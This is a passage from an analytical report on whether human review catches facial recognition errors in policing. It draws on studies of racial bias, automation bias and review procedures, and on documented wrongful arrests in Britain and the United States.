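That share is not the same as the Black share of London's population, because the force chooses where to put its cameras. More than half of its 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations, including Thornton Heath, where 40% of residents are Black, according to research by the politician Zoë Garbett that the London Assembly published. The people in a shopping street may also differ from the people who live nearby.

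The table below shows how much the assumed share affects both the comparison of false alert rates between Black people and everyone else and the chance that at least eight of ten people would be Black if the system treated everyone alike.

| Assumed Black share of people scanned | False alert rate for Black people, relative to others | Chance of eight or more by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 times | 1 in 13,000 |
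| 40% | 6 times | 1 in 81 |
| 50% | 4 times | 1 in 18 |
| 60% | 2.7 times | 1 in 6 |

On a standard test, the imbalance would be consistent with chance only if at least about 44% of the people scanned were Black. Black people make up a smaller share of Thornton Heath's population, so the force's claim is hard to accept if it compared the ten people with everyone scanned. It may have compared them with another group, such as the people on the watchlist.

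The watchlist's make-up can cause unequal false alert rates even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone, so a comparison with the crowd measures the combined effect of the algorithm and the list. To measure the algorithm's effect alone, a tester needs a balanced list, like the laboratory's.

A reviewer would also need to know the share of each group's alerts that are true. If 1,000 of the year's 2,077 alerts concerned Black people, eight false ones would mean that 99.2% of those alerts were true, compared with 99.8% for everyone else. No operator would notice that difference from experience, although Black people suffered four times as many false alerts as everyone else.

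The Met can't work out the ethnic mix of the crowd from its own scans, because it immediately deletes the face data of people who don't set off an alert. It could instead have observers record the apparent ethnicity of a random sample of passers-by. There are also few false alerts to analyse. *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 in a single year, so the force would need to publish several years of figures by ethnicity before anyone could estimate the ratio of false alert rates between groups with much precision.

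### Reasons to expect review to widen the gap

People tend to recognise faces from their own racial group better than faces from other groups, a pattern called the other-race effect. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined the results of dozens of studies. People were about 1.4 times as likely to correctly recognise a face they had seen before if it was from their own group, and about 1.6 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it was from another group.

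Those were tests of memory, but someone reviewing an alert can see both faces at once. *The Other-Race Effect Does Not Rely on Memory* (Megreya, White and Burton, 2011) reports a similar disadvantage in a task where British and Egyptian participants matched faces that stayed in view. They did worse with faces from the other country.

If a mostly white team of operators were 1.6 times as likely to accept a false alert about a Black person as one about a white person, a tenfold disparity in the machine's false alerts would become sixteenfold after review. The 1.6 figure comes from memory experiments, so this calculation only illustrates the risk. The effect also depends on who reviews the alerts. Black operators might have more trouble with white faces, and a mixed team's errors could partly balance out.

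People can also treat the same machine output differently depending on whom it concerns. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Online workers in the United States used risk scores to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, or how risky a loan would be. Green and Chen built the pretrial scores from 47,141 real cases, using age, offence type and criminal history but not race.

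The scores made people's predictions more accurate in almost every version of the experiment. But in every version, participants showed racial bias in how they responded to the scores. They also failed to judge the scores' accuracy or to rely less on inaccurate scores. In an earlier experiment, people's responses to a model disproportionately led to higher risk predictions for Black defendants than for white ones, which Green and Chen call evidence of "disparate interactions".

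These participants were laypeople who were not responsible for a real defendant, so their behaviour may not carry over to judges or police officers. However, Green and Chen cite research on real courts. Judges in Broward County, Florida, penalised Black defendants more than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category. In Kentucky, judges' use of a risk score increased racial disparities in pretrial decisions.

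A judge who becomes harsher when a Black defendant's score crosses a threshold acts much like a reviewer who accepts an alert more readily because of the person's race. If police reviewers did this, review would widen the disparity even if they could compare faces from every group equally well. Training in face comparison would not solve the problem, because the reviewers would be applying different criteria to people of different races.

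### Reasons to expect review to narrow it

The algorithm's lower accuracy for some groups could also make its errors in those groups easier for a person to catch. If it gives high scores to many pairs of Black women, some of those pairs may not look much alike to a human, while two white people might need to look unusually similar to reach the same score. The same threshold would then be more lenient for Black women than for white people.

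In Edakoth and colleagues' study, volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest band of thresholds and 21% of those from the strictest. If false alerts about Black people resembled those from the loosest band and false alerts about white people resembled those from the strictest, review would shrink a tenfold disparity to about fourfold. This is only a hypothesis, because the researchers did not define their bands by race. It also requires reviewers to see differences that the software missed, which the other-race effect could make harder.

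The best evidence that human review narrows differences between groups comes from child protection. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions by staff who used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. If staff had always followed the algorithm, the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. Under the decisions staff actually made, the difference was 9 points.

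In interviews, the workers said they looked at a family's whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm could not take into account. This fits De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that staff in the same county, who could consult its records, often corrected scores that a software fault had made too low.

The comparison with the algorithm alone is partly hypothetical because it required a rule for turning the tool's scores into decisions, and another rule would have given a different disparity. A smaller gap in investigation rates also does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in errors. Staff could narrow the gap in investigation rates by sparing Black families unnecessary investigations, by overlooking Black children who were in danger, or by investigating more white families.

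Still, the study is evidence against any general claim that people make a biased system worse. Staff with knowledge of the work and independent information, both of which Green and Chen's participants lacked, can reduce the disparity in a system's recommendations.

### Whether overseers notice discrimination

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment that tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. About 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one that the researchers had designed to be fair.

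Participants followed the two systems' advice equally often, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the biased system. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias but still reflected their own prejudices. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that some did not see correcting discrimination as their job.

Even a conscientious overseer would have found the discrimination hard to see, because it shows up only across many recommendations. Police operators face the same difficulty, particularly if false alerts are rare and many people share the work.

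Telling the overseer about the bias is an obvious remedy. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white. Participants decided whether to grant parole to people in profiles based on real criminal records. The researchers gave each race and sex the same mix of criminal histories, so the records could not explain any difference in treatment.

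Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The measure of unfairness was the difference between each person's accuracy on Black and white parole candidates, regardless of which group's was higher. The average gap fell from 26.6 percentage points when participants decided alone to 16.7 with a recommendation and 11.1 with both the recommendation and the chart.

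However, participants made only 8 decisions alone, compared with 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. Chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. The measure ignores direction, so chance gaps favouring one group don't cancel those favouring the other. The last column shows the average gap to expect if people treated both groups alike and were right 60% of the time, which is close to the participants' accuracy.

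| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | About 27 points |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | About 20 points |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | About 14 points |

The measured gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink as chance gaps would. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but that is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Comparing equal numbers of decisions would be more informative.

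The researchers also generated the charts with random numbers and balanced the recommendations across groups, so even a chart that indicated strong bias could not have helped participants correct a real one. This let the researchers control what participants saw, but it leaves open whether accurate information about a biased system would help. A police operator who learned that false alerts were more common for Black women could examine those alerts more carefully, or could dismiss more of them without a closer look and miss more targets.

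### The missing measurement for face matching

No published study seems to have measured, for each group, how often reviewers accept a face recognition system's false matches. Experiments on the other-race effect compare people's errors across groups, but researchers chose the face pairs, which may differ from the pairs an algorithm confuses. The National Physical Laboratory took its false matches from real algorithms but did not show them to reviewers.

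The two kinds of test would be easy to combine. The laboratory already has the wrong matches that its algorithms produced for each group at each threshold. Police operators could judge these wrong matches alongside true ones, without knowing which were which. The researchers would need to record the race of both the operator and the person in the image, because the other-race effect depends on the combination. They would also need many different pairs of images from each group.

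London's published figures do not show whether review raised or lowered the Black share of errors. The cameras wrongly flagged ten people, eight of whom were Black. Officers stopped six of the ten, but the force has not said how many of those six were Black. If officers stopped neither of the two people who were not Black, the Black share rose from 80% of false alerts to 100% of false stops. If they stopped both, it fell to 67%.

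## Inspections and case reports of failed review

Alert counts rarely show who made a mistake or why. Inspectors can find out by reading police files, and lawyers and journalists can find out by reconstructing a wrongful arrest. In most well-documented cases, someone looked at the facial recognition match and accepted it. The worst harm came later, because nobody checked facts unrelated to the face, such as where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

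### What the police inspectorate found

HMICFRS, the inspectorate for police forces in England and Wales, published its report on retrospective facial recognition, the searching of stored photographs after an event, in November 2026. The government requested the inspection after tests found bias in the algorithm. In its *Summary* of those tests, the government had relied on existing police procedures to protect the public, so the inspection partly tested those procedures.

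Police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 215,000, returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. The 74% figure does not measure how often the results included the right person.

The inspectors found weaknesses mainly in what investigators did after an operator had accepted a match. According to extracts quoted by Bot Mutiny, some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a possible match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate investigative action.

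An investigator who mistakes a lead for evidence removes the second of the two human checks. Suppose the operator wrongly accepts 21% of convincing false matches, as the volunteers did in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, and a careful investigator then catches nine in ten of those. About 2% of the convincing false matches would pass both checks, compared with 21% if the investigator did no checking.

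Auditors also found that some users had searched with blurred images or images containing several faces. Poor images make the software less reliable and also make the operator's review harder, since the operator has to compare the same image with the candidates. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The people in those photographs can still come up as false matches, and an operator can't tell from comparing faces that a photograph should have been deleted.

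We can't calculate a rate from "some investigators" or "a small number of cases." Even a few bad cases could imply many more across the country. If inspectors read 500 randomly chosen files and found three with inappropriate action, the same rate across 215,000 results would mean about 1,300 cases a year, with a plausible range of about 270 to 3,800. If they had instead picked files that already looked problematic, this estimate would be far too high.

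The effect of a weakness also depends on how many searches the force runs. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that in the year to March 2024, the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches of the national database and South Wales Police ran 1,727. The same poor practice would therefore affect about 18 times as many searches in London as in South Wales.

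### Missing checks and missing records

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, found similar problems when it audited five police forces. In August 2026 it reported that the forces complied with the rules better in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The ICO wanted better training and senior oversight, and clearer records of what personal information forces used and where it came from. It also found good practice, according to its own *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

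Live deployments are probably easier to supervise than retrospective searches, because a small team works from one van for a few hours, often with campaigners watching. Retrospective results go to investigators across a whole force, who may each handle only a few a year and have little chance to learn how often they are wrong.

HMICFRS found that police did not always log their use of the searches. CaraComp points out that someone could therefore become a suspect without any record of why. A force also can't calculate what share of false matches its reviewers stop if they record only the candidates they accept.

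According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), New York City police ran about 26,000 searches, and supervisors did not do the required check on about a third of them, which would be nearly 9,000. This does not establish that the unchecked matches were wrong.

The supervisor's check may also have been less useful than it sounds. A supervisor who knows that an analyst has accepted a match does not judge it independently, and Howard and colleagues found that people are swayed about as much by what they are told is another person's decision as by a computer's. New York's records could help to measure how useful the check was. If matches that supervisors did not check later proved wrong more often than those they did, the check was probably useful, unless the unchecked matches were mostly a different kind of case.

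### The reply that a match is only a lead

Police respond to such findings by saying that a match is a lead and nobody should be arrested on it alone. New York's police say that a match does not give them probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. For live alerts, the British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* similarly requires an officer to have reasonable grounds to think the person committed an offence, and any arrest must be justified. After the inspectorate's report, Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for Britain's police chiefs, said that forces remained committed to "ethical, proportionate and responsible use".

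Following this rule would have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests, but the inspectors found some investigators who either did not know it or did not apply it. Pete Fussey, who observed the London trials described earlier and has advised police on the technology, said after the report that meaningful human scrutiny was a legal requirement but that some investigators had taken the computer's suggestions at face value.

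The rule also does not specify what counts as corroboration. An officer who agrees that the two faces look alike adds very little, because the software chose the candidate for that resemblance. An officer who finds proof that the suspect's phone was in another city adds much more, but both could honestly report that they had not relied on the match alone.

The known cases involve four kinds of failure, and some involve more than one.

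| Failure | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real review took place | Police act before anyone checks the suspect's movements or alibi | Angela Lipps, Tennessee |
| The review was not independent | The second check relies on the same resemblance as the first | Alvi Choudhury, England; Robert Dillon, Florida |
| The reviewer lacked information | The images cannot settle the question, or each reviewer sees only one alert | Shaun Thompson, London; Rite Aid's customers |
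| A correct dismissal did not reach those who acted | Someone responds to the original alert | Taki Allen, Maryland |

### When the second check is another look at the face

Russell Webster's *Facial recognition technology in policing* (2026) reports that the POST briefing mentions a wrongful arrest in January 2026 that involved a retrospective search. That month, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at home in Southampton over a burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. He spent nearly ten hours in custody and said afterwards that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him.

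Thames Valley Police defended the arrest by saying that the investigating officer had based it on a visual assessment made after the match, which meant that a person had made the decision. But this was not an independent check, because the officer was comparing two faces knowing that the software had already found them similar.

The database held Choudhury's photograph from an earlier arrest in 2021 that led to no further action. The search could not have produced his name if police had deleted the photograph, so a better rule on keeping photographs would have protected him more reliably than more careful review.

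A witness can also repeat the software's mistake. In 2024, police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Facial recognition software had rated Dillon a 93% match with the man in the restaurant's footage. Police then put his photograph in a line-up, and two witnesses picked it out. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

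The 93% measured resemblance. An investigator who misread it as a 93% chance that Dillon was the man would have thought the case nearly proved before speaking to a witness.

The two identifications that followed depended on the same resemblance, so they added less evidence than they seemed to. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being the culprit before the line-up, and witnesses pick a real culprit 60% of the time. If they pick an innocent look-alike 8% of the time, as in Argueta and colleagues' experiment with the smallest set of photographs, one identification raises the chance of guilt to about 45%. If they pick the look-alike 20% of the time, as with the largest set, the chance rises only to 25%. A second witness adds less than the first, because both may be responding to the same features.

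In a similar case in New York in 2025, police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a facial recognition search and an identification by the victim. According to the *New York Times*, Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and phone records placed him about 12 miles from the scene. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charge. A supervisor who read the victim's description could have noticed the difference in height, which a comparison of the two face images would not show.

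### Why an identity document clears some people and not others

The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024. Officers accepted the alert and stopped him for 20 to 30 minutes. Thompson said they asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest even though he had shown them identity documents.

The operator made an understandable mistake in accepting the alert, because the images were not enough to establish Thompson's identity. The officers' slowness to accept his documents is harder to defend, because those were enough. The force later stopped wrongly flagged people for under five minutes each, which suggests that officers can check identity on the street much faster than they did with Thompson.

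Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in the High Court, arguing that it left officers too much freedom to decide where to put the cameras and whom to look for. The force won in 2026, but the ruling does not establish that officers reviewed Thompson's alert well.

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to take money from banks. A facial recognition search suggested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. According to the local news site InForum, a detective compared the bank's footage with her driving licence and social media photographs and concluded from her face, build and hair that she was the suspect. Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she had spent more than five months in jail by the time the case ended on Christmas Eve.

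After a live alert, reviewers must determine whether the person on the street is the person on the list, and a name and date of birth are usually enough. A retrospective search requires them to determine whether a named person committed a crime. Everyone agreed that the woman in jail was Angela Lipps, so checking her identity again could confirm that police had arrested the woman named on the warrant but could not show that the warrant named the wrong woman.

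Ordinary bank records cleared Lipps by showing that she was in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles from Fargo, at the time of the fraud. Her lawyer obtained the records, and Fargo police did not interview her until December. Several people had a part in keeping her in jail and moving her to North Dakota, but if they all took the detective's identification as settled, only one person had reviewed it.

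The police reply applies well to this case, because an investigator who treated the match as a lead would have asked where Lipps had been. The case also shows how much harm can follow when the investigator does not ask.

### Alerts that no single employee could judge

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of theft or other trouble. Employees received alerts on their phones and could follow the customer, search them, tell them to leave or call the police. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Rite Aid in December 2023. The company agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance, but disputed the allegations and said it had run only a pilot in a limited number of shops.

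According to the commission's complaint, many of the stored photographs were of poor quality, and Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. A later version of the software let employees report a "bad match", and company policy required them to, but Rite Aid did not make sure they did.

According to the complaint, the system raised more than 900 alerts for one stored photograph over five days, in more than 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. No one could have visited them all, so nearly all of the alerts must have been false. Anyone at head office who looked at the list would have seen this, but a reviewer with a single alert could not have known it.

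The average shop, however, received only about seven of those alerts. An employee there might reasonably have concluded that a known thief kept coming back, and become more suspicious with each alert. Training employees to compare faces could have stopped some of the confrontations, but the most effective step was to remove the photograph. Only someone who could see all the alerts had good reason to do that, because the repetition across shops proved the photograph useless.

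This is among the clearest examples of harm from a reviewer's lack of access to the wider system. Employees needed to know how often and where this photograph had raised an alert that day, but they did not need to browse the stored photographs.

### A correct dismissal that did not reach the police

After football practice one day in October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, with an empty crisp packet. Omnilert's software, which looks for guns in security camera footage, raised an alert. The school district's security staff examined the image, found no weapon and cancelled the alert.

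The principal did not realise that the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local police for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made Allen kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no gun.

Omnilert said that its system had worked as intended because it had raised a possible threat for people to check, and the district's superintendent defended the software in similar terms. They are right about the image review, since the reviewers had enough information and reached the correct conclusion. The alert would appear as a success for human review in a table of acceptance rates, even though the result for Allen was almost the same as if nobody had reviewed it.

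The risk arises when an alert goes to several people at once and the dismissal follows in a separate message. Suppose reviewers correctly dismiss 990 of 1,000 false alerts, but one dismissal in twenty fails to reach someone who is already responding. About 50 people would then face a police response because of a lost message, and 10 because of a reviewer's mistake. Improving the reviewers' judgement would prevent few of these responses.

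When a reviewer's dismissal of an alert is lost or ignored, the error can undo a reviewer's mistake, as in the Romford arrest, which followed a match the control room had wrongly dismissed. But in Baltimore County, a lost or ignored dismissal put a teenager in real danger of being shot.

An agency could avoid the problem by sending alerts only to the reviewer until the reviewer has decided. But when the alert is about a suspected gunman, even a minute's delay could lead to deaths, which is presumably why schools want several people to know at once. When several people are alerted, whoever calls the police has to confirm first that the alert is still active.

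### What the cases can establish about frequency

A single well-documented case can disprove the claim that review always prevents wrongful arrests. It can also reveal a weakness nobody had thought to measure, such as a reviewer's dismissal of an alert not reaching the people who act on it, but it can't show how often review fails.

Case reports alone can't show how often review fails, because a correct dismissal usually leaves no victim, lawsuit or news story. Suppose two police forces each make five wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches. Reviewers at the first force saw 100 false matches and stopped 95, while reviewers at the second saw 10,000 and stopped 9,995. The news coverage of the two forces could be the same, although reviewers at the first were a hundred times as likely to let a false match through.

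Some failures also never become known. Defendants may never learn that facial recognition led police to them, particularly if officers did not log the search. A person stopped by police for five minutes is much less likely to find a lawyer than one who spends five months in jail. The known cases are therefore only some of the failures, and the most serious ones are overrepresented among them.

Case reports contain almost no information about true matches that reviewers dismissed, since those mistakes rarely come to light. A collection of cases will therefore make reviewers look too trusting of alerts, even if they wrongly reject more matches than they wrongly accept.

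A *Washington Post* investigation published in January 2025 examined records from 23 American police departments that kept detailed information on facial recognition. It found that 15 of them had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. This is strong evidence that the failure was not confined to a few careless detectives. But the figure counts departments rather than arrests, so a department that did this once counts the same as one that did it many times. Some of the people arrested may have been guilty.

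*Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) sets out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate. People who hold that view object to surveillance itself, so better review would not change their minds. But many police forces and governments defend the technology by arguing that human review catches its errors. To support that argument, they would need to count the false matches that reviewers stopped as well as those that led to an arrest.

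## Tests of better review procedures, and what the rules require

Several changes to review procedures might have prevented the failures in these cases, but researchers have tested only some of them on face matching. Most of the changes take extra time or lead reviewers to dismiss more true alerts.

| Change | Weakness it addresses | Status for face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the verdict | Following a wrong verdict | Tested, with no significant gain in overall accuracy |
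| A second reviewer who does not know the first answer | One person's mistake deciding the outcome | Partly tested, with gains when both people are similarly accurate |
| Averaging human and machine scores | Overruling a more accurate machine | Tested, with gains when the person is not far behind the machine |
| Adding known non-matches | Accepting the only face on offer | Proposal |
| Telling reviewers how often alerts are true | Wrong expectations | Proposal; a related test found no clear effect |
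| Planting test alerts | Boredom and lack of feedback | Proposal, though baggage screening uses it |
| Requiring outside evidence | Checks that repeat the same resemblance | Already a rule in some places, but the support comes from cases, not trials |
| Choosing software by joint performance | Machine errors that people also miss | Proposal based on a laboratory experiment |

### Judging the faces before seeing the verdict

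A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the algorithm's answer has at least judged the faces independently. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, with online participants in Germany and a real algorithm that was right on 92.5% of pairs.

In their last experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs without help and 40 with the verdict visible from the start. For another 40, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer, and did so 44% of the time. Final accuracy with this method was 93.2%, versus about 92.3% when the verdict was visible from the start. The difference was not significant, but both methods beat working without help.

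The averages hide two opposite effects, which can be calculated from the paper's breakdown of the answers.

| Answers | Errors when the verdict was right | Errors when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any verdict | 10.6% | 26% |
| Verdict visible from the start | 6.0% | 28% |
| Final answers after judging first | 4.3% | 38% |

In this experiment, people who judged before seeing the machine's verdict rejected fewer correct verdicts in their final answers and agreed with more wrong ones. People who had made the same mistake as the machine got no warning, and some who had been right changed their answer when the machine's verdict differed. The wrong verdicts concerned only nine pairs of faces, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Kokje and colleagues conclude the opposite, that delaying advice can reduce overreliance on the machine at the cost of more rejections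 of correct advice.

An agency could avoid the second problem by keeping the first answer and sending disagreements to someone else. That would take more staff time, and the result would depend on how well that person judged the disputed pairs.

Letting people choose when to see advice did not improve overall accuracy either. In one experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the verdict. They did so for 27% of pairs and followed the verdict more readily than when it appeared automatically. In another, 77 people always saw the verdict but could ask for the similarity score. They asked for the score on 13% of pairs, apparently when they already doubted the verdict, and then overruled the verdict more often, even when it was right.

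On a live watchlist, hiding the score would not be enough to keep operators from knowing the software's decision, because an alert means the software has found a match. To judge without knowing that decision, operators would have to review alerts mixed with pairs the software had rejected, and they rarely have time for that.

Asking reviewers for an answer before they see the machine's output can still help an agency measure automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests this for non-urgent work in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), its paper on human oversight of automated decisions. An agency that records reviewers' answers before and after they see the output can count how often they change their minds, and whether the change was for the better.

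### Changing the score display or the wording

Showing similarity scores is easy but has done little to help people catch wrong verdicts. In their study of how the share of mismatches affects reviewers, Kokje and colleagues also had 75 people judge 160 pairs, half of them with a score beside the verdict. Scores raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, and the gain came from pairs where the verdict was right. Most wrong verdicts again had scores close to the threshold, but people did not seem to take this as a warning. The scores also made them more certain of their answers.

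Rewording the choices did not help either. Baker and Bindemann (2025), in *Decision Framing in Facial Image Comparison*, replaced the answer "different" with "not same" or "proceed to next trial". They found no evidence that the wording affected people's decisions, although the share of matching pairs (50% or 80% in one experiment) did.

### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

The EDPS paper describes two ways of having a second person check a decision. In a sequential check, the second person sees the first answer and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, both people judge the case without knowing each other's answers, so the first cannot influence the second.

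The benefit depends on how the agency combines the answers. In the worked example, with 90 true and 100 false alerts, one reviewer with the volunteers' acceptance rates confirms 60 true alerts and 21 false ones. If a second, equally good reviewer must independently agree, about 40 true alerts and 4 false ones remain. The second check spares about 17 people a false intervention but misses about 20 more targets, so it is worthwhile only if a missed target is less than about 80% as harmful as a false intervention.

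Averaging can do better than requiring two yeses. Suppose each reviewer rates every pair on a scale and the agency averages the ratings. In the simple signal detection model, the sensitivity of the average is

$$d'_{\text{average}} = \frac{d'_1+d'_2}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. Two reviewers with a d′ of 1.25 and unrelated errors would reach about 1.77 together. If the agency set its cut-off to let through the same 21 false alerts as one reviewer, they would confirm about 75 targets instead of 60. If the correlation were 0.5, because both struggled with many of the same faces, they would confirm about 66.

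Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used existing data from 73 people, including students and professional facial examiners, who had rated 84 pairs of faces. They tested averaging two people's ratings, for all 2,628 possible pairings. The closer two people were in accuracy, the more their average improved on the better person's own ratings. When their accuracy differed greatly, the average was often worse than the better person's ratings alone.

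The researchers also found that the best set of partnerships did far better than random ones. But they used the same answers to choose these partnerships and to score them, so an agency that paired its staff based on past results would probably see a smaller gain.

This experiment does not show how much it matters whether the second reviewer knows the first answer. Phillips and colleagues cite research in which discussing faces improved people's performance about as much as averaging their separate answers. But people in a discussion can give reasons, whereas a second reviewer in a sequential check may see only that a colleague said yes. Howard and colleagues found that a decision presented as a human's sways people, which is a good reason to hide the first reviewer's answer.

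Organisations may rarely use this method. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of human accuracy on low-resolution faces, found no evidence that organisations combine judgements in operational use.

### Averaging human and machine scores

Phillips and colleagues combined people's ratings with the software's similarity scores by converting the scores to the range of the ratings and averaging the two. Nobody had to decide whether to overrule the software, a step at which people in other experiments often rejected its correct answers.

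Accuracy in the table is the chance that a random true pair gets a higher match rating than a random false pair. In the last column, the researchers averaged scores only for people whose accuracy was close enough to the machine's, and replaced everyone else's answers with the machine's.

| Test | Machine alone | Everyone averaged with the machine | Selective averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 pairs, 73 people | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.969 |
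| 20 pairs, 184 people | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.975 |

People who were clearly less accurate than the machine could still improve the result. In the first test, the machine scored 0.947, and adding people who scored as low as about 0.855 helped. In the second, the lowest score that helped was about 0.77. But including everyone was risky. About a quarter of the people in the first test pulled the combined accuracy below the machine's, and in the second, the average for the whole group was worse than the machine alone.

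This follows from the formula for averaging. If the errors are unrelated, an equal average beats the better partner alone only when the weaker one has at least 41% of the better one's d′. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weaker partner needs 73%. Even with unrelated errors, a machine with a d′ of 4 would need a partner with a d′ of at least 1.7, which is about what untrained people achieve in ordinary face-matching tests. As software improves, fewer people will be accurate enough for an equal average to help.

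Giving the more accurate judgment more weight reduces this risk. If a machine has a d′ of 2, a person has a d′ of 1 and their errors are unrelated, weighting their judgments equally gives a d′ of 2.12, and the best weighting gives 2.24. In the same case, a person who hears only a yes-or-no alarm can reach at most 2.06, so some of the gain comes from using the machine's full score.

In *Crowd-powered Face Manipulation Detection*, Rathgeb, Nichols and colleagues (2022) found support for weighting in a related task, spotting digitally altered faces. They combined the decisions of up to seven of their 223 participants at a time and got the most competitive results by giving confident answers more weight.

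The gains for face recognition may be smaller in practice. Phillips and colleagues chose their accuracy limits using the same data they then scored, and the software in the first test dates from 2015. Every watchlist alert has already passed a threshold, so alert scores vary less and contain less information than scores for a full range of faces. An agency would also have to test each reviewer in advance to know whose ratings to include.

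### Adding known non-matches to the list

A reviewer who sees one candidate can only accept or reject that face. In a police line-up, the suspect stands among people the police know to be innocent, so a witness who guesses will often pick one of them. A face recognition system could do something similar for watchlist alerts, though this is only a proposal. It would show the software's candidate among five people who cannot be the passer-by, without revealing which face raised the alert, and the reviewer would choose one face or none.

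Suppose reviewers wrongly choose someone for 40% of false alerts. If they chose evenly among the six faces, they would pick the software's candidate for only about 7% of false alerts. The real figure would be higher, because the software picked that candidate for resemblance. If reviewers picked the candidate in half of their choices, the figure would be 20%. Their other choices would be known non-matches, which would harm nobody and give the agency a record of how often its reviewers guess.

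The reviewer would have to compare six faces instead of one, perhaps while the person was walking away. Reviewers could also miss more true matches, since people in one older experiment found fewer of them in arrays of ten faces than in single pairs. The added faces would need careful selection, because the software's candidate would stand out if they looked nothing like the passer-by, and reviewers would miss more true matches if they looked too similar.

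### Telling reviewers how often alerts are true

Showing the precision of past alerts on the reviewer's screen is an obvious way to correct wrong expectations, but it has only been proposed, not tested. The closest test concerns the software's overall accuracy.

In that test, Kokje and colleagues told 94 people that an algorithm was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The algorithm was the same each time and was right on about 93% of pairs. The odds of a correct answer were 34% higher than without the algorithm when people were told it was 95% accurate, 19% higher when they were told it was 70% accurate, and 36% higher when they were given no figure. The differences between these three conditions were not significant.

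People did seem slightly more willing to accept wrong verdicts after hearing the high figure and to reject correct ones after hearing the low figure. This could be chance, since only 14 pairs had wrong verdicts. The test also cannot show whether honest information helps, because the 70% figure was false and a reviewer who believed it would make worse decisions.

About 99.4% of this year's alerts in London were true. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.25 who knew that figure and used it perfectly would accept practically every alert if a false intervention and a missed target were equally harmful. Even if a false intervention were ten times as harmful, the reviewer would accept about 95% of the false alerts, because their impression of the photographs would seldom be strong enough to outweigh the odds. Better protection against false interventions has to come from better evidence, such as a quick identity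 check.

Calculating the figure properly also takes a lot of work, because the agency would need to investigate a sample of dismissed alerts to find out how many were true.

### Planting test alerts

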